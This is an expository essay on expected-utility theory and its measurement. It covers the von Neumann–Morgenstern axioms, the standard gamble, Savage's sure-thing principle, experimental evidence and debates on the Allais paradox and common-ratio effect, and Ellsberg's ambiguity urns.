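# Violations of expected-utility theory and the problem of specifying objectives from human preferences

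## The axioms of expected utility and what they let us measure

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose between options whose results are uncertain. Its oldest idea, from Daniel Bernoulli, is that a sensible buyer averages the worth of the outcomes to him, which economists call their utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Bernoulli described a lottery ticket in 1738 with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and argued that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it while a pauper could not. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, so both men would buy it if they were maximising average money. Bernoulli's explanation was that each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

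That left open where the numbers come from. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get them from choices. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions, called axioms, chooses as if maximising the average of one utility function. An observer who sees enough of those choices can work out the function. The theory therefore appeals to people who have to write down what somebody else wants, such as a doctor comparing treatments for a patient or an engineer setting a machine's objective. But people break the axioms in systematic ways.

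### Preferences over lotteries

Someone who prefers A to B finds A more desirable, and someone who is indifferent finds them equally desirable. Economists often identify preference with choice itself, but most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The difference matters when somebody chooses badly, because only the philosophers' view allows that a person can choose something other than what they prefer.

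A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, and a sure outcome is simply a lottery with one entry. A utility function attaches a number to every outcome. To get the expected utility of a lottery, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms mention no utilities at all, only preferences:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
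- Transitivity: a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some mixture of A and C that the person finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a person finds A at least as good as B exactly when she finds a mixture of A with C at least as good as the same mixture of B with C. This holds for every C, and for every mixture that leaves A and B some chance.

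The theory also assumes that a person treats a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries the same as the single lottery with the same final odds. This rules out enjoying or disliking the suspense of a two-stage gamble.

Each of these axioms can be disputed. Completeness seems plausible when a person is comparing investment portfolios, but much less so when she is comparing making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty. The usual fallback, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is to allow gaps in her ranking as long as she could fill them without violating another axiom.

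The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. She now has A again but less money, and a trader can repeat the cycle. Critics reply that different comparisons may depend on different attributes, such as speed for one pair of cars, safety for the next, and beauty for the last.

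Many people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death. This choice is consistent with continuity, but the same people say they would not accept any chance of dying, however small, for $10, which seems to violate it.

The case for independence rests on the fact that only one outcome of a lottery happens. Suppose a coin decides whether you get C or get to choose between A and B. If you get C, your choice makes no difference. Otherwise, you face the same choice between A and B that you would have faced without the coin. In a meal, bread may be worth more because soup comes with it, but a lottery never gives you two of its outcomes together. Independence is nevertheless the axiom that people most famously violate, in examples where what they might have had seems to affect how much they value what they get.

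### From independence to a weighted sum

Completeness and transitivity alone guarantee only that some numerical score ranks the person's lotteries. That score could depend on the probabilities in any way. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, calls independence the cornerstone of the theory because it requires the score to be "linear in the probabilities".

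By continuity, every outcome between the best and the worst available is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. Each outcome's u is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble, so u is 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst.

Independence lets us replace each outcome in any lottery with its equivalent gamble, because the person is indifferent between the two and everything else in the lottery stays the same. Replacing every outcome in turn leaves a two-stage lottery whose only final results are the best and worst outcomes. The overall chance of the best outcome is the sum, over the original outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its u.

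Finally, between two gambles on the best and worst outcomes, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of the best. This also follows from independence, because the gambles differ only in some probability that goes to the best outcome in one and the worst in the other. So the person ranks all lotteries by the sum of probability times u, which is expected utility.

Linearity means that moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another changes the score by the same amount, whatever the starting probabilities. For example, raising the chance of a disaster from 0% to 1% lowers the score exactly as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

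### The standard gamble

The same argument also gives a way to measure utility, called the standard gamble. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the outcomes are holidays, and the person likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The standard gamble measures where Bangkok falls between the other two on that person's utility scale.

We set U(Amsterdam) = 0 and U(Cardiff) = 1, then offer a person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of Cardiff and a 10% chance of Amsterdam. We lower the chance of Cardiff if she takes the gamble and raise it if she takes Bangkok, until she is indifferent. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. The gamble then has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, and since she finds Bangkok equally good, U(Bangkok) = 3/4. If she had instead been indifferent at a 5% chance of Cardiff, U(Bangkok)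 would have been 0.05, barely above U(Amsterdam).

The values 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff were arbitrary. If we assign them 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way from the lower value to the higher. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. By Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries if and only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. Choices therefore determine everything about the utility function except its zero and its unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

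Only some statements stay true when the scale changes. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales. But Bangkok is worth three quarters of Cardiff on the first scale and four fifths on the second, so we can't learn anything about the person from that ratio.

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between uncertain options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example about whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. The best choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between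 utilities, and choices among gambles are needed to reveal them.

We also can't use these numbers to compare one person with another. Two people may both rank Cardiff first and put Bangkok at 3/4, even though one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option. Each person's scale has its own zero and unit, and we can't work out from their choices how to convert one scale to the other.

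### A picture of the theory

For lotteries over three outcomes, economists often illustrate the axioms with a diagram. EconPort's *Indifference curves and the "Fanning-Out" hypothesis* describes it for a worst outcome x1, a middle outcome x2 and a best outcome x3, with probabilities p1, p2 and p3. The horizontal axis shows p1 and the vertical axis shows p3. A third axis is unnecessary because p2 = 1 − p1 − p3. Every lottery over the three outcomes is a point in a right-angled triangle. The origin represents getting the middle outcome for certain, the right corner the worst, and the top corner the best.

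Moving up shifts probability from the middle outcome to the best, and moving left shifts it from the worst to the middle. Both are improvements for anybody, so preference increases towards the upper left. The new lottery stochastically dominates the old one, meaning it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of outcome, and a higher chance for some.

Now join up the lotteries that a person finds equally good. Under expected utility they satisfy

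U(x1)p1 + U(x2)(1 − p1 − p3) + U(x3)p3 = constant,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope [U(x2) − U(x1)] / [U(x3) − U(x2)]. The slope contains no probabilities. Every indifference line in the triangle therefore has the same slope, and the whole map consists of parallel straight lines.

For the holidays the slope is (3/4) / (1/4) = 3. If one percentage point of probability moves from Bangkok to Amsterdam, the person needs three points moved from Bangkok to Cardiff to make up for it. The line from the origin, where Bangkok is certain, meets the sloping side of the triangle, where only Amsterdam and Cardiff are possible, at a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. That point is the standard gamble, so measuring Bangkok's utility means finding where this one line ends, and expected utility then determines all the other lines.

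The independence axiom forces this shape. Mixing two lotteries with a third lottery C, in the same proportion, moves both points towards C, so the segment between them shrinks but keeps its direction. If a person is indifferent between the original lotteries, independence implies that she is also indifferent between the mixtures. Indifference curves therefore have the same direction everywhere.

When the outcomes are sums of money, we can see a person's attitude to risk by comparing her indifference lines with a second family of lines, which join lotteries with the same average payment. Moving up and to the right along one of these lines raises the chances of both the best and the worst payment without changing the average, so the lottery only becomes riskier. For payments of $0, $50 and $100, these lines have slope 1. A person whose indifference lines are steeper than that dislikes the added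 risk, and one whose lines are flatter likes it. Someone with U($50) = 3/4 has indifference lines of slope 3, so she prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Her certainty equivalent for that gamble, the sure amount she finds exactly as good, is below $50.

### Savage and the inference of probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries specify the probability of each outcome, but in most decisions the probabilities are not given. A mountaineer considering a summit attempt may have good weather statistics, but she must still judge how far they apply to that mountain on that day.

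In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) replaced lotteries with acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, without being given the probability that it is rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, but no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten.

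Savage inferred a person's probabilities from their choices. Suppose a man has a brown egg and a white egg, and will win a dollar if the one he picks turns out to be good. Whatever happens, he will also receive good eggs to replace both, so only the dollar depends on his choice. If he picks the brown egg, then in Savage's sense he considers it more probable that the brown egg is good than that the white one is.

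The inference requires further axioms. For instance, the man must choose the same egg when the prize falls from a dollar to a penny, and he must value a dollar equally in every state of the world. Given the full set of axioms, Savage proved that a person's preferences among acts determine a single probability function and a utility function that is again fixed except for its zero and unit. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern assume the probabilities and derive the utilities, while Savage derives both.

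In Savage's system, the counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle. He introduced it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the deal. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican candidate would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democratic candidate would win. So he should buy now, without knowing who will win. Apart from the assumption that people can rank their options, Savage knew of no other principle outside logic that finds such ready acceptance.

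The story leans on what the businessman would do if he *knew* something, and Savage did not want undefined talk of knowledge among his axioms. His formal version mentions only acts and their results:

| Act | If event E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

Someone who finds g at least as good as f must find g′ at least as good as f′. If E does not happen, f and g both give Z, and f′ and g′ both give W, so only X and Y should matter to either choice. The businessman's conclusion then follows in two steps. Buying only if the Republican wins is better than not buying at all, because the two plans differ only in that event. Buying whoever wins is better still, because it differs from the second plan only if the Republican loses. By transitivity, buying whoever wins is better than not buying at all. The argument assumes that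 the purchase does not influence the election.

### Describing, advising and measuring

Savage saw that his postulates could be read empirically, as predictions of what people will do, or normatively, as a test of consistency. He thought them a crude and shallow empirical theory, useful in limited domains, and wanted them chiefly "to police my own decisions for consistency". He compared them with logic, which nobody considers wrong just because people often make mistakes in it.

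Savage admitted that he could not really refute someone who understands the postulates, violates them, and prefers his own taste to the theory. He could only report that when he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the discomfort of someone caught in a contradiction, and that on a second look he no longer held at least one of the three preferences. This is an honest but rather modest foundation. Most people share that discomfort about cycles of preferences, but they may not feel anything similar about independence.

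The descriptive and normative readings of expected utility theory have to be judged separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, but that this does not settle whether people ought to follow it.

A third use of the axioms is measurement, which is more vulnerable to violations than their normative use. In *Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making*, the philosopher Suppes argued that introducing numerical probabilities and utilities requires methods of measurement and a theory that properly supports them. In the standard gamble, the method is to search for the point of indifference, and the axioms are the theory. Without them, the answer "3/4" is only a fact about one choice between Bangkok and one gamble.

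Suppose a person treats a 3/4 chance as though it were 0.6. She then values the gamble, and therefore Bangkok, at 0.6 on the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The experimenter still records 3/4 and cannot detect the error from that one answer.

Further answers can test whether U(Bangkok) is 3/4. If it is, the same person should be indifferent between an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam and a 3/8 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, because both have an expected utility of 3/8. More generally, as Machina points out, there are several ways to assess a utility function, and under the theory they should all yield the same one apart from the choice of zero and unit, but in practice they yield different ones.

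Measuring utility depends on whether people's answers satisfy the axioms, not on whether the axioms are good advice. A patient might accept independence after an afternoon's reflection and still violate it when filling in the questionnaire used to measure their utilities.

Even getting honest answers about preferences can depend on the axioms. Savage gives the example of a hot man who would most like a swim, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim and is entitled to it, an experimenter can't find out how he ranks the shower against the beer, because any further offer would be in addition to the swim. W. Allen Wallis suggested a solution to Savage. The man ranks all three, and the experimenter draws two at random and gives him whichever of those he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank them truthfully, provided that his preference between the shower and the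 beer, once those two are drawn, is the same as it was before anyone mentioned a draw. This condition is an application of the sure-thing principle.

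## Allais's lotteries and the independence axiom

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries which, he thought, a sensible person could answer in a way that the independence axiom rules out. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. Later experimenters often turned them into one and five million dollars:

| Lottery | What it pays |
|---|---|
| A | $1M for certain |
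| B | 10% chance of $5M, 89% chance of $1M, 1% chance of nothing |
| C | 11% chance of $1M, 89% chance of nothing |
| D | 10% chance of $5M, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people choose A over B and, separately, D over C. A makes them rich for certain, and they see no reason to take even a 1% risk of losing that for a chance of being richer. With C and D, they will probably win nothing either way, and an 11% chance of winning feels much like a 10% chance, so they choose the larger prize. Economists call this pair of choices the Allais paradox.

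### Why no utility function fits

Take the expected utility of A and subtract that of B:

U(1M) − [0.10U(5M) + 0.89U(1M) + 0.01U(0)] = 0.11U(1M) − 0.10U(5M) − 0.01U(0).

Now take the expected utility of C and subtract that of D:

[0.11U(1M) + 0.89U(0)] − [0.10U(5M) + 0.90U(0)] = 0.11U(1M) − 0.10U(5M) − 0.01U(0).

The two results are identical, so an expected-utility maximiser takes A and C if the expression is positive, and B and D if it is negative. Nobody who strictly prefers A to B and D to C can be maximising expected utility, whatever her utility function.

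Set U(0) = 0 and U(5M) = 1. The expression is then positive exactly when U(1M) is above 10/11. Choosing A therefore implies that U(1M) is above 10/11, while choosing D implies that it is below. Dislike of risk doesn't explain choosing both A and D either. B pays $1.39 million on average and D pays $500,000, each more than its alternative, so a person who cared only about the average would take B and D. A very cautious person would have U(1M) close to 1, so she should take A and C.

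A raffle with 100 numbered tickets gives the same odds and makes the conflict with Savage's sure-thing principle easier to see:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| C | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5M | $0 |

A and B pay the same if any ticket from 12 to 100 is drawn, and so do C and D. With that column covered, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Savage, who at first picked A and D, changed one of his answers after laying the lotteries out this way.

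In the triangle diagram, A sits at the origin and B lies one percentage point to the right and ten up. C and D lie far to the right, and the step from C to D is the same as the step from A to B. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C must have indifference curves with a slope above 10 near the origin and below 10 near the right-hand corner. Expected utility rules out this pair of preferences because it allows only parallel straight lines. Machina later described such curves as "fanning out".

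### Allais's reason

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais presented the choices as a normative argument, about "the rational man" and not "the real man". Allais was defending A and D as answers that a reasonable person could give and stand by, not just predicting that people would make mistakes.

Allais based his defence on what he called complementarity, the idea that an outcome's importance in a lottery depends on the other outcomes around it. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, quote his remark that the complementarity effect of one chance in 100 of winning nothing is weak in the choice between C and D. That chance is the only thing that makes winning a fortune uncertain in B, whereas in D it raises the chance of winning nothing from C's 89 in 100 to 90 in 100.

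Defenders of independence reply that only one outcome happens. If ticket 1 comes up, the holders of B and D have each given up a million dollars and have nothing. Allais could accept that and still say that a person chooses before the draw and judges the lottery as a whole. Seen that way, A offers a guarantee, which is a feature that no single ticket has. The two sides disagree about whether a person may care about such features for their own sake, which the algebra can't settle.

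### The two effects in general form

In Allais's second example, a person may prefer 100 million francs for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, yet prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million, even though both chances of winning have shrunk by a factor of 100. The version most experimenters know comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In 1979 they offered people a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. In their sample, 80% took the sure $3,000 in the first choice and 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. They based their own theory, in which people weight probabilities unevenly, partly on results like this.

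Both examples fit the same scheme, set out in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026). It uses a high prize H, a middle prize M and two numbers p and r between 0 and 1. Any remaining probability is the chance of winning nothing.

| Problem | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence | M for certain | H with probability pr, M with probability 1 − r | M with probability r | H with probability pr |
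| Common ratio | M for certain | H with probability p | M with probability r | H with probability pr |

Allais's example with millions is the common-consequence problem with p = 10/11 and r = 0.11. In that problem, A and B share a 1 − r chance of M, which C and D replace with a 1 − r chance of nothing. In the common-ratio problem, C and D are A and B with the chances of winning multiplied by r. If U(0) = 0, the expected utility of A minus that of B is U(M) − pU(H) in the common-ratio problem and r times that in the common-consequence problem. The expected utility of C minus that of D is r[U(M) − pU(H)] in both. Since r is positive, these differences have the same sign, so someone who obeys the theory chooses either A and C or B and D.

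The common-consequence effect and the common-ratio effect are the tendencies to choose A and D in their respective problems. Choosing B and C violates independence just as much, but in the opposite direction, and economists call this the reverse effect.

### How robust are the effects?

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko re-examined data from published experiments and found that the evidence for both effects, which economists had long treated as settled facts, was much more mixed. Blavatskyy and colleagues (2022) covered 81 experiments on the Allais paradox from 29 studies. A companion paper, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022), covered 143 designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of answers.

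| Result | Allais paradox | Common ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard effect | 38 designs (47%) | 85 designs (59%) |
| No clear effect | 27 designs (33%) | 43 designs (30%) |
| Reverse effect | 16 designs (20%) | 15 designs (10%) |

A design belongs in the top row if A-and-D answers outnumber B-and-C answers by more than chance would explain. That can happen even when nearly everyone obeys the theory. In one laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller, with small hypothetical prizes, only 4 of 79 participants violated the independence axiom, but all four answered A and D, which was enough to put the design in the top row. At the other extreme, 56% of participants in a design by Baillon and colleagues answered B and C, and 3% answered A and D.

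The wording of the lotteries is among the design features that most affect people's answers. When the economist John Conlisk gave 236 people Allais's choices in their basic form, 44% answered A and D and 7% answered B and C. When he gave 212 others a version in three steps, the figures were 11% and 17%. Both versions had the same final odds, so the comparison casts doubt on the theory's assumption about staged lotteries as well as on independence. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that the staged form makes the problem easier to think through and so reduces errors.

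The paradox also depends on the probabilities Allais chose. Going from A to B takes 11 percentage points away from the middle prize and gives ten of them to the top prize and one to the bottom. C therefore offers an 11% chance of the middle prize and D a 10% chance of the top one, a difference that people can easily ignore. If the experimenter instead splits the points evenly between the top and bottom prizes, C might offer a 50% chance of the middle prize and D a 25% chance of the top one. That difference is hard to overlook, and the paradox tends to reverse. In one such experiment by Blavatskyy in 2013, 44% of 70 participants chose B and C, and only 4% chose A and D.

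In the common-ratio problem, the size of r has the strongest influence. Leland and colleagues offered 137 participants a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $40. With r at 0.75, 24 of them answered A and D. With r at 0.05, 87 did, but only 41 did when the experimenters displayed the same odds differently. The gap between the prizes also matters. Blavatskyy ran an experiment with 93 participants and a top prize of $40. With a middle prize of $35, he counted 14 A-and-D answers and 6 B-and-C answers. With a middle prize of $15, he counted 5 and 31.

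The effect of money is harder to determine, because hardly anyone can afford to run experiments with real millions. Across the Allais experiments, A-and-D answers outnumbered B-and-C answers by about three to one when the prizes were hypothetical, while B and C were slightly ahead when the prizes were real. However, in the regression by Blavatskyy and colleagues, larger prizes made the Allais pattern more likely even when the money was real, so real stakes alone may not make people obey the theory. For the common ratio, larger real prizes went with fewer A-and-D answers, but Blavatskyy and colleagues could not distinguish that effect from zero once they allowed for similarities between experiments run in the same country.

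Experimenters have also tended to reuse the probabilities that produced the effects in earlier studies. McGranaghan and colleagues found that 34 of the 81 Allais designs use Allais's probabilities. In those designs, A-and-D answers lead B-and-C answers by 17 percentage points on average, while in the other 47, B and C lead by 3 points. For the common ratio, the lead is 30 points with Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and 19 points with others. So the common-ratio effect is weaker but still present when the probabilities change, whereas the Allais paradox depends largely on Allais's particular lotteries.

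### Could noise explain the common-ratio effect?

People often give different answers when they face the same choice twice. In 2005 the economist Graham Loomes warned that this inconsistency might produce some of the common-ratio effect, even among people who follow expected-utility theory apart from random errors.

Suppose that someone scores each lottery by its expected utility plus a random error, which is fresh each time and typically just as large for one lottery as for another. The chance that she picks the better lottery then depends on how far apart the two are:

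P(A) = G(U(M) − pU(H)) and P(C) = G(r[U(M) − pU(H)]),

where G equals one half when the gap is zero and rises with the gap. Scaling the probabilities down by r shrinks the gap but leaves the errors as large as before. Her answers to the second choice are therefore closer to a coin toss.

Suppose everyone in a group truly prefers A and C, but only 80% choose A because the rest make errors. If r is 1/4 and the errors follow a bell curve, about 58% will choose C. If each person's two errors are independent, a third of the group will choose A and D, and only 12% will choose B and C. An experimenter would report a clear common-ratio effect even though nobody in the group has the preference it is supposed to reveal.

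If the group truly prefers B and D, the same errors produce a reverse effect. But experimenters have mostly chosen prizes for which the majority takes A, so this bias would favour the standard result. The argument does not apply in this simple form to Allais's lotteries over millions, because in the common-consequence problem the two options differ in expected utility by the same amount in both choices. Errors of equal size would therefore make both answers equally unreliable.

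McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to get round the problem by asking people for amounts instead of choices. With Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries, they would ask what sure amount is exactly as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what amount would make a 25% chance of getting it exactly as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility both answers solve U(m) = 0.8U(4,000), because the factor of 1/4 cancels. A person with a real common-ratio preference should give a higher answer to the second question. If errors push answers up and down equally, they will cancel out in the averages.

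In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference. They also gave the same participants ordinary paired choices and used those choices to show how noise can create the common-ratio effect in people who have no such preference.

### The reply to the valuation test

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object to both halves of this argument. They first object to the model of noise, which adds a separate random error to every lottery. The resulting ranking on any given occasion almost certainly violates independence, and may even place a lottery below one that it stochastically dominates. They consider this a strange way to describe someone who follows expected utility with some noise.

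They prefer a model by Gul and Pesendorfer in which a person's utility function varies from one occasion to the next, but on each occasion she maximises its expected value without error. Then r cancels out every time, and she chooses A exactly as often as she chooses C. In this model noise cannot create a common-ratio effect, so the original interpretation of the old experiments holds. Which model is right is an empirical question. People may choose inconsistently because they misread lotteries or lose concentration, which would fit the first model better, or because their appetite for money changes from hour to hour, which would fit the second.

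Their other objection is that errors in valuations need not cancel out. If a person's utility for money is its square root, an 80% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so its true certainty equivalent is $64. If her judgement is off by one unit of utility, up or down equally often, she will say $81 or $49, which averages $65. In the scaled-down question with r = 1/4, she must divide the utility by 1/4 to find the amount, which turns the same error into four units. She will say $144 or $16, which averages $80. An experimenter who compares $65 with $80 will wrongly conclude that she has a common-ratio preference.

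Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove more generally that if p is above one half, any two positive averages could come from an expected-utility maximiser with some power utility function and some pattern of symmetric errors. In this model, comparing averages is reliable only if people are risk-neutral. An alternative test is to count how often the second answer exceeds the first, but this can also mislead if a person's two errors are correlated in certain ways.

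This is a good reason not to assume that valuations are unbiased, but it does not explain the 2024 result. In the square-root example the bias favours finding a common-ratio effect, and McGranaghan and colleagues found none. To hide a real effect in the averages, errors would have to raise the answers about sure amounts more than the answers about scaled-down chances. The proof shows that this could happen but is not evidence that it did.

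Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend going back to choices but using a stricter test, which counts a common-ratio effect only if a majority chooses A and a majority chooses D. In the example above, where 80% chose A and 58% chose C, this test correctly finds no effect, because errors reduced the majority for C without overturning it. Applied to the 143 published designs, the strict test finds a common-ratio effect in 41% and a reverse effect in 7%. Kahneman and Tversky's original result also meets the strict test for a common-ratio effect.

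The strict test can still go wrong when people in a group have different preferences. Suppose that two thirds of a group truly prefer A and C, and the rest truly prefer B and D. If the majority always choose A but toss a coin between C and D, while the others make no mistakes, then two thirds of the group choose A and two thirds choose D. The strict test counts this as a violation, though each person has expected-utility preferences. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test that allows for such uneven errors will hardly ever reject expected utility, even when it is false. In their 10,000 simulations of choices by people who follow Kahneman and Tversky's theory, a test that allows for such errors rejected expected utility 3 times, while the strict test rejected it 9,727 times.

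When they applied the strict test to the choices from the 2024 experiment, they found a common-ratio effect in 10% of the problems and a reverse effect in another 10%. They attribute the low figure to the experiment's wide range of prizes and probabilities. They calculate that even someone who follows Kahneman and Tversky's theory would switch from A to D in only 383 of 3,645 arbitrary problems, because in most of them one lottery is much better than the other. This accounts for the 10% of problems with a common-ratio effect but not for the reverse effects, since their simulated person never switches from B to C. The strict test therefore gives good reason to believe that many published designs detected a real violation, but much weaker reason to believe that a common-ratio preference holds everywhere.

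### Mapping both effects together

In their 2026 paper McGranaghan and colleagues looked at how both effects change with p and r. They recruited 2,102 participants online and used 20 combinations of p and r, of which each participant saw four. For every combination they asked for three valuations, all of which involve a prize that the participant has to name. With M = $27, p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the questions come to this:

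- Which prize would make a 90% chance of it exactly as good as $27 for certain?
- Which prize would make a 9% chance of it, together with a 90% chance of $27, exactly as good as $27 for certain?
- Which prize would make a 9% chance of it exactly as good as a 10% chance of $27?

An expected-utility maximiser names the same prize each time. A person who names a smaller prize is more willing to take the risk, so the common-ratio effect appears as a higher answer to the 90% question than to the 10%-of-$27 question. The test for the common-consequence effect compares the answers to the two questions that mention a 9% chance.

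Neither effect covers the remaining comparison, between the two questions that offer $27 for certain. The lottery with a 9% chance of the prize and a 90% chance of $27 is a mixture that gives the sure $27 with 90% probability and the gamble with 10%. Under independence, a mixture of two lotteries can never be better than both of them. Yet participants asked for a smaller prize to accept the mixture than to accept the gamble, so for some prizes they would turn down the gamble but prefer the mixture to the sure $27.

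This liking for mixtures grew as either p or r fell. The common-ratio preference grew as r fell, and disappeared at the two largest values of r. The common-consequence preference depended mainly on p: it was small and in Allais's direction when p was large, but substantial and in the reverse direction when p was small. Both effects matched their textbook descriptions close to the famous examples, where p is large and r is small. Across much of the remaining range, the average participant had a modest common-ratio preference, a clear reverse common-consequence preference and a liking for mixtures.

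These averages come from valuations, so Echenique and Tserenjigmid's objections apply here too. But the participants also chose directly between lotteries, with prizes selected so that the biases from noise would roughly balance out, and these choices showed the same average patterns. The map is therefore less likely to be a side effect of one method.

The combination of effects that McGranaghan and colleagues found most often is a problem for the theories that economists built to accommodate the Allais paradox. In their standard forms, the leading theories predict both effects in the usual direction, and none of them can produce this combination. McGranaghan and colleagues propose a model in which people weigh the total chance of winning something against the average value of what they might win. The model fits the main pattern, but they designed it after seeing these data, so it still needs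 to be tested on new data.

Even the most common combination accounted for only 15% of the individual observations. The researchers estimated that about half of the variation in valuations came from real differences in preference and the rest was noise. An analyst correcting someone's measured utilities for violations of independence would therefore need to know about the person as well as the probabilities in the question.

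## Ellsberg's urns and unknown probabilities

Allais told people the odds of every lottery he offered them. In ordinary life people seldom know the odds, so Savage proposed inferring a person's own probabilities from her choices. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described simple bets on which many people's choices fit no set of probabilities.

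His first problem uses two urns, each with 100 balls, each red or black. The ratio is unknown in Urn I, while Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour. A person wins $100 if she draws the colour she has bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from Urn II whichever it is. On Savage's reading, such a person thinks that red and black are both more likely in Urn II than in Urn I, which is impossible because the probabilities of red and black add up to one in each urn.

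Economists say that she faces risk with Urn II, where she knows the probabilities, and ambiguity with Urn I, where she doesn't. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over similar unknown ones, and ambiguity seeking is the opposite.

Ellsberg's second problem needs only one urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black and yellow in an unknown mix.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
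|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Bet I has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, and bet IV has exactly a 2/3 chance. Bet II's chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and bet III's anything from 1/3 to 1.

### Why no probability fits

If the person assigns probabilities r, b and y to drawing red, black and yellow, and U($100) = 1 and U($0) = 0, then the expected utility of each bet is her probability of winning it. Preferring I to II requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, so no probabilities are consistent with both preferences.

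The derivation never uses the number of red balls, so no guess about the urn's contents can make her choices consistent with expected-utility theory. A different attitude to money can't either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing. Her choices also directly violate the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II pay the same as each other if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. If yellow is ignored, the choice between I and II is identical to the choice between III and IV.

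Allais's lotteries leave an observer without a utility function for the chooser, but her beliefs about the odds are known because the experimenter has told her what they are. With Ellsberg's urn, the observer doesn't know her beliefs either. Savage's method infers probabilities and utilities from the same choices, so it can't recover either from bets on black. Suppose a woman prefers a certain $25 to a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black. She may think black is unlikely, dislike risk, or dislike not knowing the odds, and an observer can't tell from her choice which of these reasons apply.

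The problem is limited to events with unknown odds. The same woman's other bets may show that she gives red a probability of 1/3, and Ellsberg assumes that an observer can still measure her utilities using bets on coins and dice.

### Ellsberg's evidence and his defence

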